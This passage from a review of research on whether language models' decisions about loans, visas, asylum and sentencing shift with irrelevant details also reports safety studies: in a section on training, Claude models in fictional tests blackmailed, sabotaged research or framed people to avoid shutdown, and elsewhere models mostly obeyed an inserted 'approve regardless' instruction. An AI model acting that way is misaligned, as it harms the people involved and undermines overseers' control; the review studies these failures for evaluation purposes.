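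In sentencing, lawyers may also disagree on the right answer. Suppose the usual sentence is 12 months, and a panel of lawyers agrees that the caring duties justify a reduction of one to four months, but not on the exact figure. A model that gives 12 months in every version is too rigid, and one that gives six months goes beyond the range. A model that gives ten months for the plain account and eight for the moving one stays within the range both times, but it still gives better writers a shorter sentence. An auditor can detect that two-month difference without knowing the correct sentence.

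It is difficult to write two accounts that differ only in wording. "I could not get out of bed for weeks" is more moving than "I was unwell", but it is also better evidence of a serious illness. Lawyers would have to check that the plain version contains every legally relevant detail of the moving one. They would also have to specify the stage of the decision, because remorse can be relevant to sentencing but not to guilt. The simulated jurors' response to remorse is therefore hard to classify as a bias without knowing what the severity scores were meant to measure.

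Chun and Elkins acknowledge the limits of their measure, naming disability accommodations and end-of-life care, as well as asylum, as areas where insensitivity to emotional content may be undesirable.

### Rigid and ungrounded judgments

Few studies measure rigidity as a failure in its own right. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries and had law professors and practising lawyers write three judgments for each. One followed the court's actual decision, a rigid one applied the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and an ungrounded one argued from the story on legal grounds that the record did not support. The researchers compared the type of outcome and the length of the sentence to find which of the three judgments a model's outcome was closest to. The table gives the results for 128 cases.

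| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that when commercial models (the first four) make errors, they tend to fall back rigidly on the statute's default outcome, while open models tend to rely on unsupported grounds. This describes the mix of errors, not how often each kind occurs. Every open model gave at least as many rigid outcomes as every commercial one. The commercial models' errors look rigid mainly because so few of them were ungrounded. The pattern also rests on small numbers, since GPT-5.6 got only eight cases wrong and Gemini's errors split seven to five.

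The commercial models came closest to the court's outcome in 84% to 94% of cases, which is encouraging for the use of capable models in discretionary decisions. But they chose the exact sentence in 68% to 85% of cases, and that is a harder test than coming closest to one of three options. The study did not vary irrelevant details within a case, so it measures whether models use circumstances roughly as courts do, not whether they ignore a moving style.

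Agreement with courts is an imperfect measure of how well a model decides. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. It treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, but acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown. A decision-maker who always stayed near the average would do well on this measure even when an unusual case called for a different sentence. Bar-Ilan University instead proposes judging such systems on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. In a waiver application, the effect of the facts on the decision measures sensitivity, which a consistent model can lack entirely.

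Attempts to make a model less responsive to stories could also make it more rigid. Tu and colleagues tried several methods on Qwen3.8-27B. Without them, the model gave 39 ungrounded outcomes and 19 rigid ones. Telling it to reason strictly from statute and facts to a conclusion reduced the ungrounded outcomes to 18, but the rigid ones rose to 23. A method that had the model search legal materials reduced the ungrounded outcomes to two, but 23 were again rigid. The rise from 19 to 23 could be chance, but neither of these two methods reduced rigidity.

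The researchers' own system reduced both kinds of error, to seven ungrounded and 12 rigid outcomes. It first establishes each element of the offence from the evidence, then gives the model lessons about how courts have treated comparable circumstances. When Tu and colleagues removed those lessons, the errors shifted towards the statutory default. An immigration office that adds a warning to ignore emotional appeals should therefore check that the model still approves waiver applications with strong evidence of hardship.

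## Politically contested decisions

Politicians campaign on immigration, sentencing and welfare far more than on mortgage refinancing or emergency triage. The same detail might therefore change a model's decision on a visa application but not on a loan application, even if the rules for both are equally clear. A decision's political charge is how far it touches a publicly contested issue. An auditor could measure it by surveying supporters of opposing parties and calculating the gap between their views on that issue.

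Many politically contested decisions are also emotional and legally complex, and concern people whom discrimination law protects. An asylum appeal usually has all of these features, but other decisions have only some of them. Deciding whether a foreign engineer's salary meets the wage required for a visa is politically contested, but it is not emotional and the law requires only a comparison of two figures. A parent's plea for a sick child to see a doctor sooner is emotional, but no political party opposes treating sick children. A patent dispute can be complex without being emotional or contested. A mortgage applicant's name may suggest their race without making the application a political issue.

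A topic's political charge also depends on place and time. Household registration, which classes Chinese citizens as rural or urban, is contested in China but means little to most American voters.

### Three ways it could matter

In the text that models learn from, people's nationality and vocabulary often correlate with their political opinions. A model may therefore treat such details as evidence of what someone believes, or of the answer the user wants. If so, their effect should depend on the issue. Chinese nationality might matter in a file that mentions Taiwan but not in a car loan application, and its effect could reverse from one issue to another.

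Text about contested groups may also leave a model with strong associations. If news reports often mention Muslims alongside terrorism, a model may connect the two in any file. The effect should then appear across domains in the same direction, so an audit of loan files could detect it. It might still be larger where the association seems relevant to the decision, as in a security check.

Developers also train models to be even-handed about politics and to avoid discrimination. This training could suppress shifts in contested domains, and a lending audit would then overstate the problem in immigration decisions. It could also overcorrect, so that a model refuses to decide or favours a group that people tend to disfavour. These effects should differ between developers, and between versions of a model before and after this training.

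These mechanisms can operate together. Zero drift in a visa file may mean that none of them is operating, or that neutrality training has cancelled out an association.

### GPT-4 as an immigration officer

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They showed the models 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants and asked which immigrant in each pair had the better case for admission to the United States. The profiles varied at random in nine attributes, including country of origin, gender, education and job plans. Jens Hainmueller and Daniel Hopkins had earlier run the same experiment with people acting as immigration officials.

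Mao and Zhao estimated a coefficient β for each attribute. If two applicants differ only in their country, the probability of choosing the applicant from country A over the one from country B is 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)). The table shows the probability, calculated from their coefficients, that each applicant would be chosen over an otherwise identical applicant from India.

| Country of origin | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
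|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Poland | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Somalia | 43% | 46% | 53% |
| Sudan | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Iraq | 35% | 48% | 59% |

People penalised applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. GPT-3.5 treated applicants from Iraq and Sudan almost the same as those from India, and GPT-4 favoured both groups over Indian applicants. Mao and Zhao conclude that nationality was not a major factor for the models, partly because most of the country coefficients were not statistically significant. Most of GPT-3.5's coefficients were not significant, but five of GPT-4's nine were. GPT-4 would choose an Iraqi applicant over an otherwise identical Mexican applicant about 65% of the time.

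Mao and Zhao also interviewed the models about their reasoning. GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, although it had tended to favour Iraqis and Sudanese when choosing. The model could evidently make the negative association, but this did not determine its choices. Neutrality training that overcorrected would explain this, but so would sympathy for people from countries at war. The prompt gave no criteria for admission, so the experiment cannot show whether the preference broke a rule.

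A similar preference appears in a much less contested setting. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Karim and Tan, 2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from a country in the Global North and the other from the Global South. Averaged over both orders of presentation, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small open models favoured the North, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing the person from the South 30% of the time and Gemma 3n 15%.

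The three large models mostly responded to national income. They strongly favoured people from poor countries, but had little or no preference for the South when both countries were equally rich. Income could therefore explain why GPT-4 favoured Iraqi and Sudanese immigrants, even if political charge had no effect. But income cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 also favoured Germans and Poles.

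The results also depended on whether a model judged a single request or chose between two people. In a pilot, AlDahoul and colleagues sent the same five models one request at a time, and every model approved every request. An office that decides each application separately might therefore see none of the preferences that appear in paired choices.

Claude sometimes refused to choose, usually saying that deciding by nationality would be discrimination. It refused in 3.3% of cases overall, but in 8.2% of cases about datasets and 0.1% of cases about articles. It also refused more often when the person from the North came first (5.7%) than when that person came second (1.0%). Irrelevant details can therefore affect refusals as well as decisions.

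### A statement by "a person from China"

The best evidence for political signals comes from *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Germani and Spitale had four models write a total of 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100%, once with no source and nine times with a stated source, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another language model. The four models gave 192,000 ratings in total.

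When the stated source was a person from China, agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, developed by a Chinese company, had the largest drop. The table shows how its agreement changed from its ratings of the same statements without a source.

| Topic | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| All 24 topics | −6.2 |
| International relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza) | −24.4 |
| War in Ukraine only | −23.2 |
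| War in Gaza only | +1.2 |
| Environment | None visible |

International relations was one of eight equal-sized topic groups, so it accounts for about half of the overall drop. Within a single group, DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply for statements about media freedom, but not for those about health misinformation or social media regulation.

The pattern fits better with an assumption that people share their government's position than with a general bias against Chinese people, which would probably have lowered agreement on the environment as well. For example, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a proposal for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0%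 when the source became "a person from the USA".

Germani and Spitale offer two explanations. The models may have learned to associate nationality with official positions, or later training may have rewarded them for reflecting those positions on sensitive subjects. The ratings are consistent with either explanation. Taiwan was also the topic on which the models agreed least when they saw no source, so ratings on this politically charged topic were more uncertain to begin with. Uncertain ratings may be easier to move, as decisions near a boundary are.

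A model's assumption that people agree with their government could be particularly harmful in asylum cases, because many claims depend on the applicant's opposition to that government. If a model treats a Chinese applicant's support for press freedom as implausible, it may discount the belief that puts the applicant in danger. This is a hypothesis, because Germani and Spitale measured agreement with statements, not applicants' credibility. An immigration office could test it by giving the model the same account of dissent several times and changing only the applicant's nationality.

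### Partisan wording and partisan users

Political wording can also change the opinions that models express. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on contested subjects in several countries, using questions whose premise favoured one side or the other. Switching the premise moved the multiple-choice answers of one open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, by 1.26 points on a five-point scale.

The user's identity can have a similar effect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared models' answers to political survey questions when the user claimed different affiliations. Answers to a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation differed greatly from the models' default answers, while answers to a researcher from the progressive Center for American Progress were close to those given to an academic with no stated politics.

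The asymmetry may arise because the default answers already lean towards one party. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures the positions models take when helping people write, found every tested model closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues, but could not determine why. If models also respond to users' apparent politics when making decisions, a border enforcement agency and a refugee charity could get different recommendations on the same visa file.

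Not every partisan cue has this effect. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on how party loyalty influences people's opinions, using ten language models in place of human participants. One of the original experiments concerned oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the United States as children. When people there learned that the parties were polarised on the issue, they moved towards their own party's position. No model's responses closely matched the human pattern in any of the four experiments.

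This is consistent with the findings about users' identity. If researchers have not assigned a model a party, it has no side to favor, but it can still adapt to what a user seems to want.

Only three of the ten models gave enough valid answers in all four experiments. In the experiment on drilling and the DREAM Act, the subject significantly affected the number of missing answers for only one model. Immigration therefore did not generally provoke more refusals than oil drilling, which is also contested.

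These experiments all measured opinions, which may not affect a decision about a particular person. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* used a model to simulate jurors in controversial US criminal cases. The political ideology that the prompt assigned to a juror strongly affected how severely the model judged the defendant. A political stance in the prompt can therefore influence verdicts, but an official's prompt would not normally include one.

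Models also differ in the emotions they associate with political groups. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), Llama3 associated anger, disgust, fear and sadness more strongly with Democrats, while Mistral and human participants associated them more strongly with Republicans. Claude Haiku showed a significant difference only for fear, which it associated more strongly with Republicans. If such associations affect decisions, an office cannot assume that two models will be biased in the same direction.

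### Sentencing

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested models on criminal sentencing, a contested type of decision. They started with 1,100 documents from Chinese courts and changed one detail at a time, covering 65 attributes such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age and whether the trial was broadcast online. Legal experts helped exclude crimes for which a detail might be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

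Changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average, even with the randomness setting at zero. Hu and colleagues then tested 96 changes in each model for a consistent effect on the length of the sentence. At a significance threshold of 0.1, chance alone would produce about ten significant results per model. Of the 15 models tested at the zero setting, 14 had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

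Demographic details had more significant effects than other details, but political controversy does not explain the whole pattern. The level of the court and the measures imposed before trial, such as detention, were among the attributes with the most bias. Neither is an obvious subject of political dispute, and both may indicate how serious a crime is, since higher courts usually hear more serious cases. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in ten models, while the victim's age did in only one.

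When a detail affected the sentence, the effect tended to be in the same direction as in earlier findings about human courts. For example, women received shorter sentences, and defendants with rural household registration received longer ones. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also showed more bias. This fits the idea that models learn associations from legal text, and it means that choosing a sentencing model for its accuracy alone is risky. However, none of the models was very accurate, as their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

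Human asylum decisions vary in ways that a model could learn. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reviews studies of US immigration courts in which an applicant's chance of success varied with the judge, including the judge's gender and appointing president. Judges appointed by George H. W. Bush granted asylum more often than those appointed by George W. Bush or Barack Obama, so the differences do not simply follow party lines.

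The war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o also involved a contested conflict. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence, and the unsympathetic one was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal, so nationality and remorse changed together. GPT-4o's decisions did not clearly differ between the defendants, but this is weak evidence that neither detail mattered, because opposite effects could have cancelled out.

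### Lending and refugee claims in one benchmark

A direct comparison would test the same irrelevant detail in a contested domain and a less contested one. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) presents a benchmark that does this for anti-Muslim bias, using loan applications, refugee claims, job applications and posts that a moderator might remove. Each file has five versions that differ only in whether they describe the person as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The evidence is ambiguous under the stated criteria, so a small bias could change the result.

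Some of the benchmark's other prompts include news articles that are neutral, about an old conflict, or about a recent one. If associations cause the bias, coverage of a recent conflict might strengthen it. Adding the same articles to the loan and refugee files would show whether the effect occurs in both domains.

So far, *MIRAGE* provides a design but no findings. Its abstract reports large gaps between Muslims and others, but its limitations section describes the numerical results as placeholders. These results are therefore not evidence that refugee decisions are more biased than lending decisions.

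The loan task requires a choice between approval, review and refusal, while the refugee task requires a one-paragraph summary that somebody has to score, so a difference in results could come from the form of the answer rather than the domain. The main measure is also an absolute difference, which random variation alone can make positive.

Summaries are still worth testing, because an official who reads only the summary may never see what the model left out. An essay from the Heinrich Böll Foundation describes a language model that the UK Home Office introduced to summarize asylum seekers' testimony. Officials say it saves 23 minutes per transcript.

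### One threshold in three files

Few studies vary how politically charged a decision is while keeping the rule fixed. Mao and Zhao tested only immigration and gave the models no rule. Hu and colleagues tested only sentencing. Germani and Spitale compared more and less charged topics, but their models rated statements instead of deciding cases. Kearney and colleagues found that users' identity affected answers about benefits and politicised facts, but also medical advice.

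The closest comparison comes from two of Chun and Elkins's cases. Hardship stories produced a drift of +0.4 points when a business loan depended on a debt ratio, and +0.3 when a skilled-worker visa depended on a salary. Their asylum-deadline case, which was both contested and highly emotional, showed no drift. These results suggest that whether a decision is politically contested matters little when a model only has to compare two numbers, but the cases also differed in their facts and wording.

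Research on people offers a better design. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues presented the same invented data as evidence about either a skin cream or gun control. Because only the subject changed, they could test whether people's politics affected how they read the numbers.

An auditor could do the same with the following three files, in which the applicant qualifies only if the first amount is no higher than the second.

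| Decision | First amount | Second amount |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Monthly debt payments, $4,100 | Lender's limit (40% of income), $4,000 |
| Skilled-worker visa | Required monthly wage, $4,100 | Salary offered, $4,000 |
| Welfare benefit | Monthly household income, $4,100 | Income limit, $4,000 |

Every applicant misses the threshold by $100, and no rule allows exceptions. Each file has one version with a neutral text and one in which the applicant describes grief after a brother's death. A story about job loss would be a worse choice because it could suggest how far the applicant is to blame for needing help, which affects judgements of who deserves welfare. As a positive control, the auditor lowers the first amount to $3,900, which should lead to approval.

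Capable models will probably deny all three applications with or without the story. That would support using them to apply simple thresholds in contested domains, but it would not show how they respond when they have to use judgement. For a second test, the auditor can add a $150 payment to each file and leave it unclear whether the payment is regular enough to count. The auditor then adjusts the evidence until the model approves about half the applications in each domain with the neutral text. Otherwise, differences in how close the cases are to the boundary could be mistaken for effects of political charge.

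Each mechanism predicts a different result in this second test.

| Mechanism | Drift from the story | Effect of naming a contested group |
|---|---|---|
| Political signals | Larger for the visa and benefit if the story suggests that the user wants leniency | Depends on the issue and may reverse between files |
| Strong associations | About the same in all three files | Same direction in all three files, including the loan |
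| Neutrality training | Smaller or reversed for the visa and benefit, or more refusals | Close to zero or reversed, or more refusals |

Associations with the word "visa" may make a model stricter, but they would affect both the neutral version and the story. Adjusting the evidence until half the applications succeed largely removes that effect. Associations with a group can still affect the comparison when the auditor names the group in only one version.

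Suppose the drift is +2 points for the loan, +7 for the visa and +6 for the benefit. On average, the two contested decisions then drift 4.5 points more than the loan. To test whether political signals cause this difference, the auditor can change the user from a refugee charity to a border enforcement agency. If the visa drift falls from +7 to +1 while the loan drift stays at +2, the model is probably responding to the user's apparent preferences.

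The auditor also has to count refusals. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 visa applications and denies the other 50 with the neutral text, but approves 45, denies 45 and refuses to decide 10 with the story. The approval rate across all applications falls from 50% to 45%, but an auditor who leaves out the refusals would calculate 50% both times and find no drift.

Comparing the drift in two domains takes about four times as many answers in total as measuring it in one, because there are four versions instead of two and each needs twice as many answers. With approval rates near 50%, an auditor would need about 9,500 independent answers per version of each file for an 80% chance of showing that two equal drifts differ by less than 3 percentage points. The auditor would have to spread these answers over many sets of files instead of rerunning one. At the price Chun and Elkins paid, all three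 files would cost less than $20.

Even with many sets, political charge would still vary with the domain, because the visa and benefit files are contested and the loan files are not. To separate the two, the auditor could add a visa that few people dispute, such as one for a visiting orchestra, and a loan that many do, such as one from a fund reserved for minority-owned businesses. If political charge causes the drift, the drift should appear in the contested loan and be weaker in the orchestra's visa. If immigration itself is the cause, the drift should appear in both the contested visas and the orchestra's.

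## What models have seen in training

A model has probably also learned more about lending than about immigration. Many websites explain credit-score cut-offs to borrowers, while most immigration files are confidential. A model may ignore a hardship story in a loan file partly because its training included many similar decisions. If so, its invariance might not extend to a kind of decision that was rare in training.

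In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers then adjust its behaviour with example answers and with ratings from people or other models. Training-data salience is how often and how prominently a type of decision or bias test appeared in either stage.

### Formats, tests and targeted domains

Training can make a model familiar with a decision task in three ways. The model may have learned a decision format, such as approving applicants who reach a minimum score. It may have learned to pass a well-known bias test, such as swapping the names on résumés. Or its developer may have trained it to behave well in particular domains, such as hiring.

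These make different predictions about a domain that is rare in training. Suppose a canal authority uses a model to decide who may moor a houseboat. An inspector scores each boat, and the minimum score is 680. One applicant's boat scores 672, and the applicant's letter describes months of insecure housing.

| What is familiar to the model | Prediction for houseboat permits |
|---|---|
| The decision format | The story has no effect, because the rule works like a credit-score rule. It might have one if the authority used a less common procedure. |
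| The bias test | Swapping the applicant's name has no effect. A detail that few tests have used, such as dialect, might have one. |
| Domains the developer targeted | Irrelevant details have larger effects than in hiring or lending, because no developer trained the model on houseboats. |

Training data can include a lot of one kind of text about a domain and little of another. Immigration is constantly in the news, so the data contains a great deal of writing about it, but probably few complete case files. An auditor who calls a domain rare therefore needs to specify which kind of text is rare.

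### A credit score of 723

Chun and Elkins considered whether models had memorised the right decisions for standard cut-offs, such as a credit score of 680. They wrote four more cases with cut-offs that are unlikely to appear in training data: a credit score of at least 723, debt payments of no more than 37.5% of income, blood glucose above 187 milligrams per decilitre, and a difference of more than 0.37 in a grade average. Three models gave 480 valid answers, all of them correct. For each model and case, the approval rate was the same with a hardship story as with neutral text.

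The reported drift is +0.2 points, with an interval from −7.3 to +7.7, which would normally be inconclusive. The interval is probably this wide because the calculation counts differences between cases as noise, as it seems to have done in the main test. The accuracy is more informative, because a model that makes no errors cannot drift. If half of the answers followed a story and none of those was wrong, the models' error rate on these prompts is unlikely to be above about 1.5%, so any drift is probably well within the ±3 margin.

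This is good evidence that the cut-off need not be familiar. A model that can compare 672 with 680 can also compare 710 with 723. But the rest of each file remained familiar, since credit scores, debt ratios, blood glucose and grade averages are all standard measures, and the cases came from the same three domains as the main test. A model might have learned from many examples that lenders disregard hardship, whatever their cut-off. It would then pass the test with 723, but the houseboat applicant's letter could still change its decision.

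An auditor could find out by changing one feature at a time. One file could keep the loan but replace the credit score with an invented "repayment index" that must be at least 723. Another could keep the number but replace the loan with the houseboat inspection. If drift appeared only with the houseboat, resisting it would probably require a familiar domain. The auditor would also need to check that the model applied the houseboat rule correctly with neutral text, because the cause might otherwise be difficulty with the rule, as may have happened with Llama-3-8B in immigration.

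Chun and Elkins give two further arguments against memorisation, both weaker than the experiment. They first argue that memorisation cannot explain why decisions stay the same when only the story changes. But a model that had memorised "below 680, deny" would deny the loan whatever the letter contained. Their second argument is that eight models with different training data behaved alike, but large collections of web text overlap, and all of them probably include explanations of credit scores.

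They propose a more direct test but have not run it. If robustness comes from examples of loan applications or triage, researchers should be able to trace it to those examples. One method, influence functions, estimates how a model's output would change if a particular training example had been given more or less weight. Another, membership inference, estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. It could show that loan decisions were in the data, but not that they caused the model to ignore hardship stories.

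A rival hypothesis in the same paper is that models learn to give instructions priority over other text in a prompt. Robustness of that kind should extend to houseboats, whereas robustness learned from loan files might not. Chun and Elkins report another result that fits this hypothesis. Inserting an instruction to approve regardless raised the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%, so the models mostly obeyed inserted instructions even though they ignored stories.

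The study also tried to find out whether later training is necessary. A version of Qwen3 8B that had only been pretrained failed to answer in the required form 68.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for two models with later training. But those two were DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3-8B, not the fully trained version of Qwen3 8B, so the models differed in other ways too. The interval for the pretrained model's estimated drift runs from −17.6 to +13.9 points. The comparison suggests that later training teaches a model to follow the procedure, but it does not show when in training a model learns to disregard stories.

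### Race named and race implied

If models have learned to pass familiar bias tests rather than to ignore race, a less familiar sign of race should still affect their decisions. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used dialect as that sign in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, social media posts in either African American English or Standardized American English. In one set of 2,019 pairs, both versions had the same meaning, such as bad dreams that "be feelin too real" and bad dreams that "feel too real". The prompts never mentioned race.

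In two experiments, the models judged hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a post by the defendant. When the crime was unspecified, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standardized American English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

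The gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points are almost the same size in log-odds, at 0.29 and 0.26. An audit that used only clear-cut cases could easily miss a bias of this strength.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans most strongly with words such as "brilliant" and "passionate" when a prompt named the group, but they associated speakers of African American English with words such as "aggressive" and "suspicious". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, with GPT-3, an earlier model that was not. The table shows how favourable the top five adjectives were on average, on a scale from −2 to +2.

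| How the prompt conveyed race | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| By naming the group | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Through dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The adjectives became much more favourable when the prompt named the group, but changed only slightly when the prompt used the dialect, and that slight change could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this difference to awareness. Developers recognise open racism, so they filter it out of training data and train models not to express it, but few people were aware of prejudice against a dialect, and the usual tests did not check for it. This explanation fits the results, although GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback.

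Other results for GPT-3.5 fit the same pattern. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, it favoured African Americans when prompts stated their race. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, it favoured White applicants when only names suggested race. When dialect was the cue, it convicted speakers of African American English more often. Black people did worse as the sign of race became less explicit, although the studies used different tasks and sometimes different versions of the model.

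Hofmann and colleagues found a similar prejudice in employment, where models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, so the dialect results are not evidence of a difference between domains. The important difference was between names and dialect as signs of race. An employer whose model ignored names would still have needed to test dialect on its own applications. The size of the effect may also depend on the unusual task. The models had no rules to apply and only a social media post to judge, while a real case file would contain other evidence.

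The newest of the twelve models is a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the conviction rates don't describe current systems. Audits of newer models cover only parts of the question. Basu and Chakraborty found low flip rates for names in all ten domains, which suggests that invariance to names extends well beyond résumés, at least in short invented cases. Priest's audit of writing style and Kearney and colleagues' study of earlier conversations both found small average effects. None of these studies tested whether dialect affects a criminal verdict. An auditor could repeat the trials with current models, adding witness statements and physical evidence to each file and asking speakers of both dialects to check that the defendant's two statements mean the same thing.

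### Was criminal justice a special target?

Basu and Chakraborty found that models rarely changed their decisions in education, customer service or criminal justice. They infer that developers targeted these domains in alignment training, which is intended to make models behave well.

The study includes no information about what the developers did, so the inference depends on whether targeted training is the best explanation for low flip rates. The customer service results make this doubtful, because developers have little obvious reason to target bias in the handling of support requests. They have a much stronger reason to target bias in hiring, where researchers and regulators have looked for discrimination for decades, yet hiring had the second-highest flip rate for authority.

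Easy cases would explain all three low rates just as well. In the published criminal justice example, police arrest a 28-year-old accountant who has two grams of marijuana and no criminal record, and who cooperates with the officer. Most models would probably choose the diversion programme over probation or prison, whatever the defendant's name. GPT-5.2's higher flip rates on cases built from real criminal records also suggest that the invented cases were too easy.

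The results for names do not support the hypothesis either. If developers had targeted criminal justice, concern about race would be the most likely reason, so names should have had especially little effect there. But criminal justice was the only one of the ten domains in which names caused more flips than either authority or framing. The counts are only about four, three and two, so the order could easily be chance.

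The benchmark results fit better with the idea that developers targeted certain details rather than certain domains. Names caused the fewest flips overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 4% of its decisions when the name changed but 10% when the authority changed. Basu and Chakraborty state that names were never a model's worst category, but in their figures names were the worst category for GPT-OSS-120B, with two flips compared with one each for authority and framing.

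Even this pattern does not require targeted training. A model that weighs evidence well might respond more to credentials than to names, because an expert's credentials can be evidence about a claim, while a name is not evidence about a loan. The distinction matters to an immigration office. If developers trained models to ignore names everywhere, the models should also ignore names in visa files, but that training would be no reason to expect them to ignore hardship stories.

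### Training on the test and training on reasons

Developers can study the effects of targeted training directly, because they control what a model learns. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this for a different kind of failure in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional tests, where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

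| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these cases with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the tests had only a modest effect. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. The training text least similar to the tests was advice, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. This advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar cases. The quality of the explanations also mattered, since misbehaviour remained at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's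 statement of its values.

Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Including reasons in the training data is probably not the whole explanation, since the larger set of cases like the tests also contained reasoning and still did worse than advice on the audit. Training on a different kind of situation may also have helped.

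Kutasov and colleagues studied the conduct of AI agents, so their results apply to loan and visa decisions only by analogy, but they point to a problem with relying on audits. If a developer trains a model on thousands of loan files with hardship stories until the stories have no effect, the bank's audit will show no drift, but perhaps only because the training covered loan files. Before the training, the same general tendency could have produced the decisions in both domains, so the bank's result might have been some guide to immigration decisions, but afterwards it could be a much poorer one. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it can hide a problem without removing it.

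They also propose that where later training is thin, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without software tools, and this was not enough for agents that use them. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another AI.

If the same holds for decisions about people, the result in a neglected domain should depend on the training text about it. In sentencing, that text includes court decisions that reflect human disparities. This would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that biases in the sentences models gave tended to run in the same direction as those in human courts. For houseboat permits there may be almost no relevant text, and a model might rely on what it has learned about permits in general.

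Evidence on how far alignment training spreads is mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI, between pretraining and the final stages. The two kinds of document led to similar results on realistic chat and agent tests. A similar method had worked at Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs, and found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later training. The studies used different models and documents, so it is not clear which difference matters.

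Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents devised training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. Targeted training can therefore carry over to new tests of the same failure. This is closer to what an immigration office needs, which is for a model that ignores irrelevant stories in loan files to ignore them in visa files too. But the study did not test decisions in different institutions.

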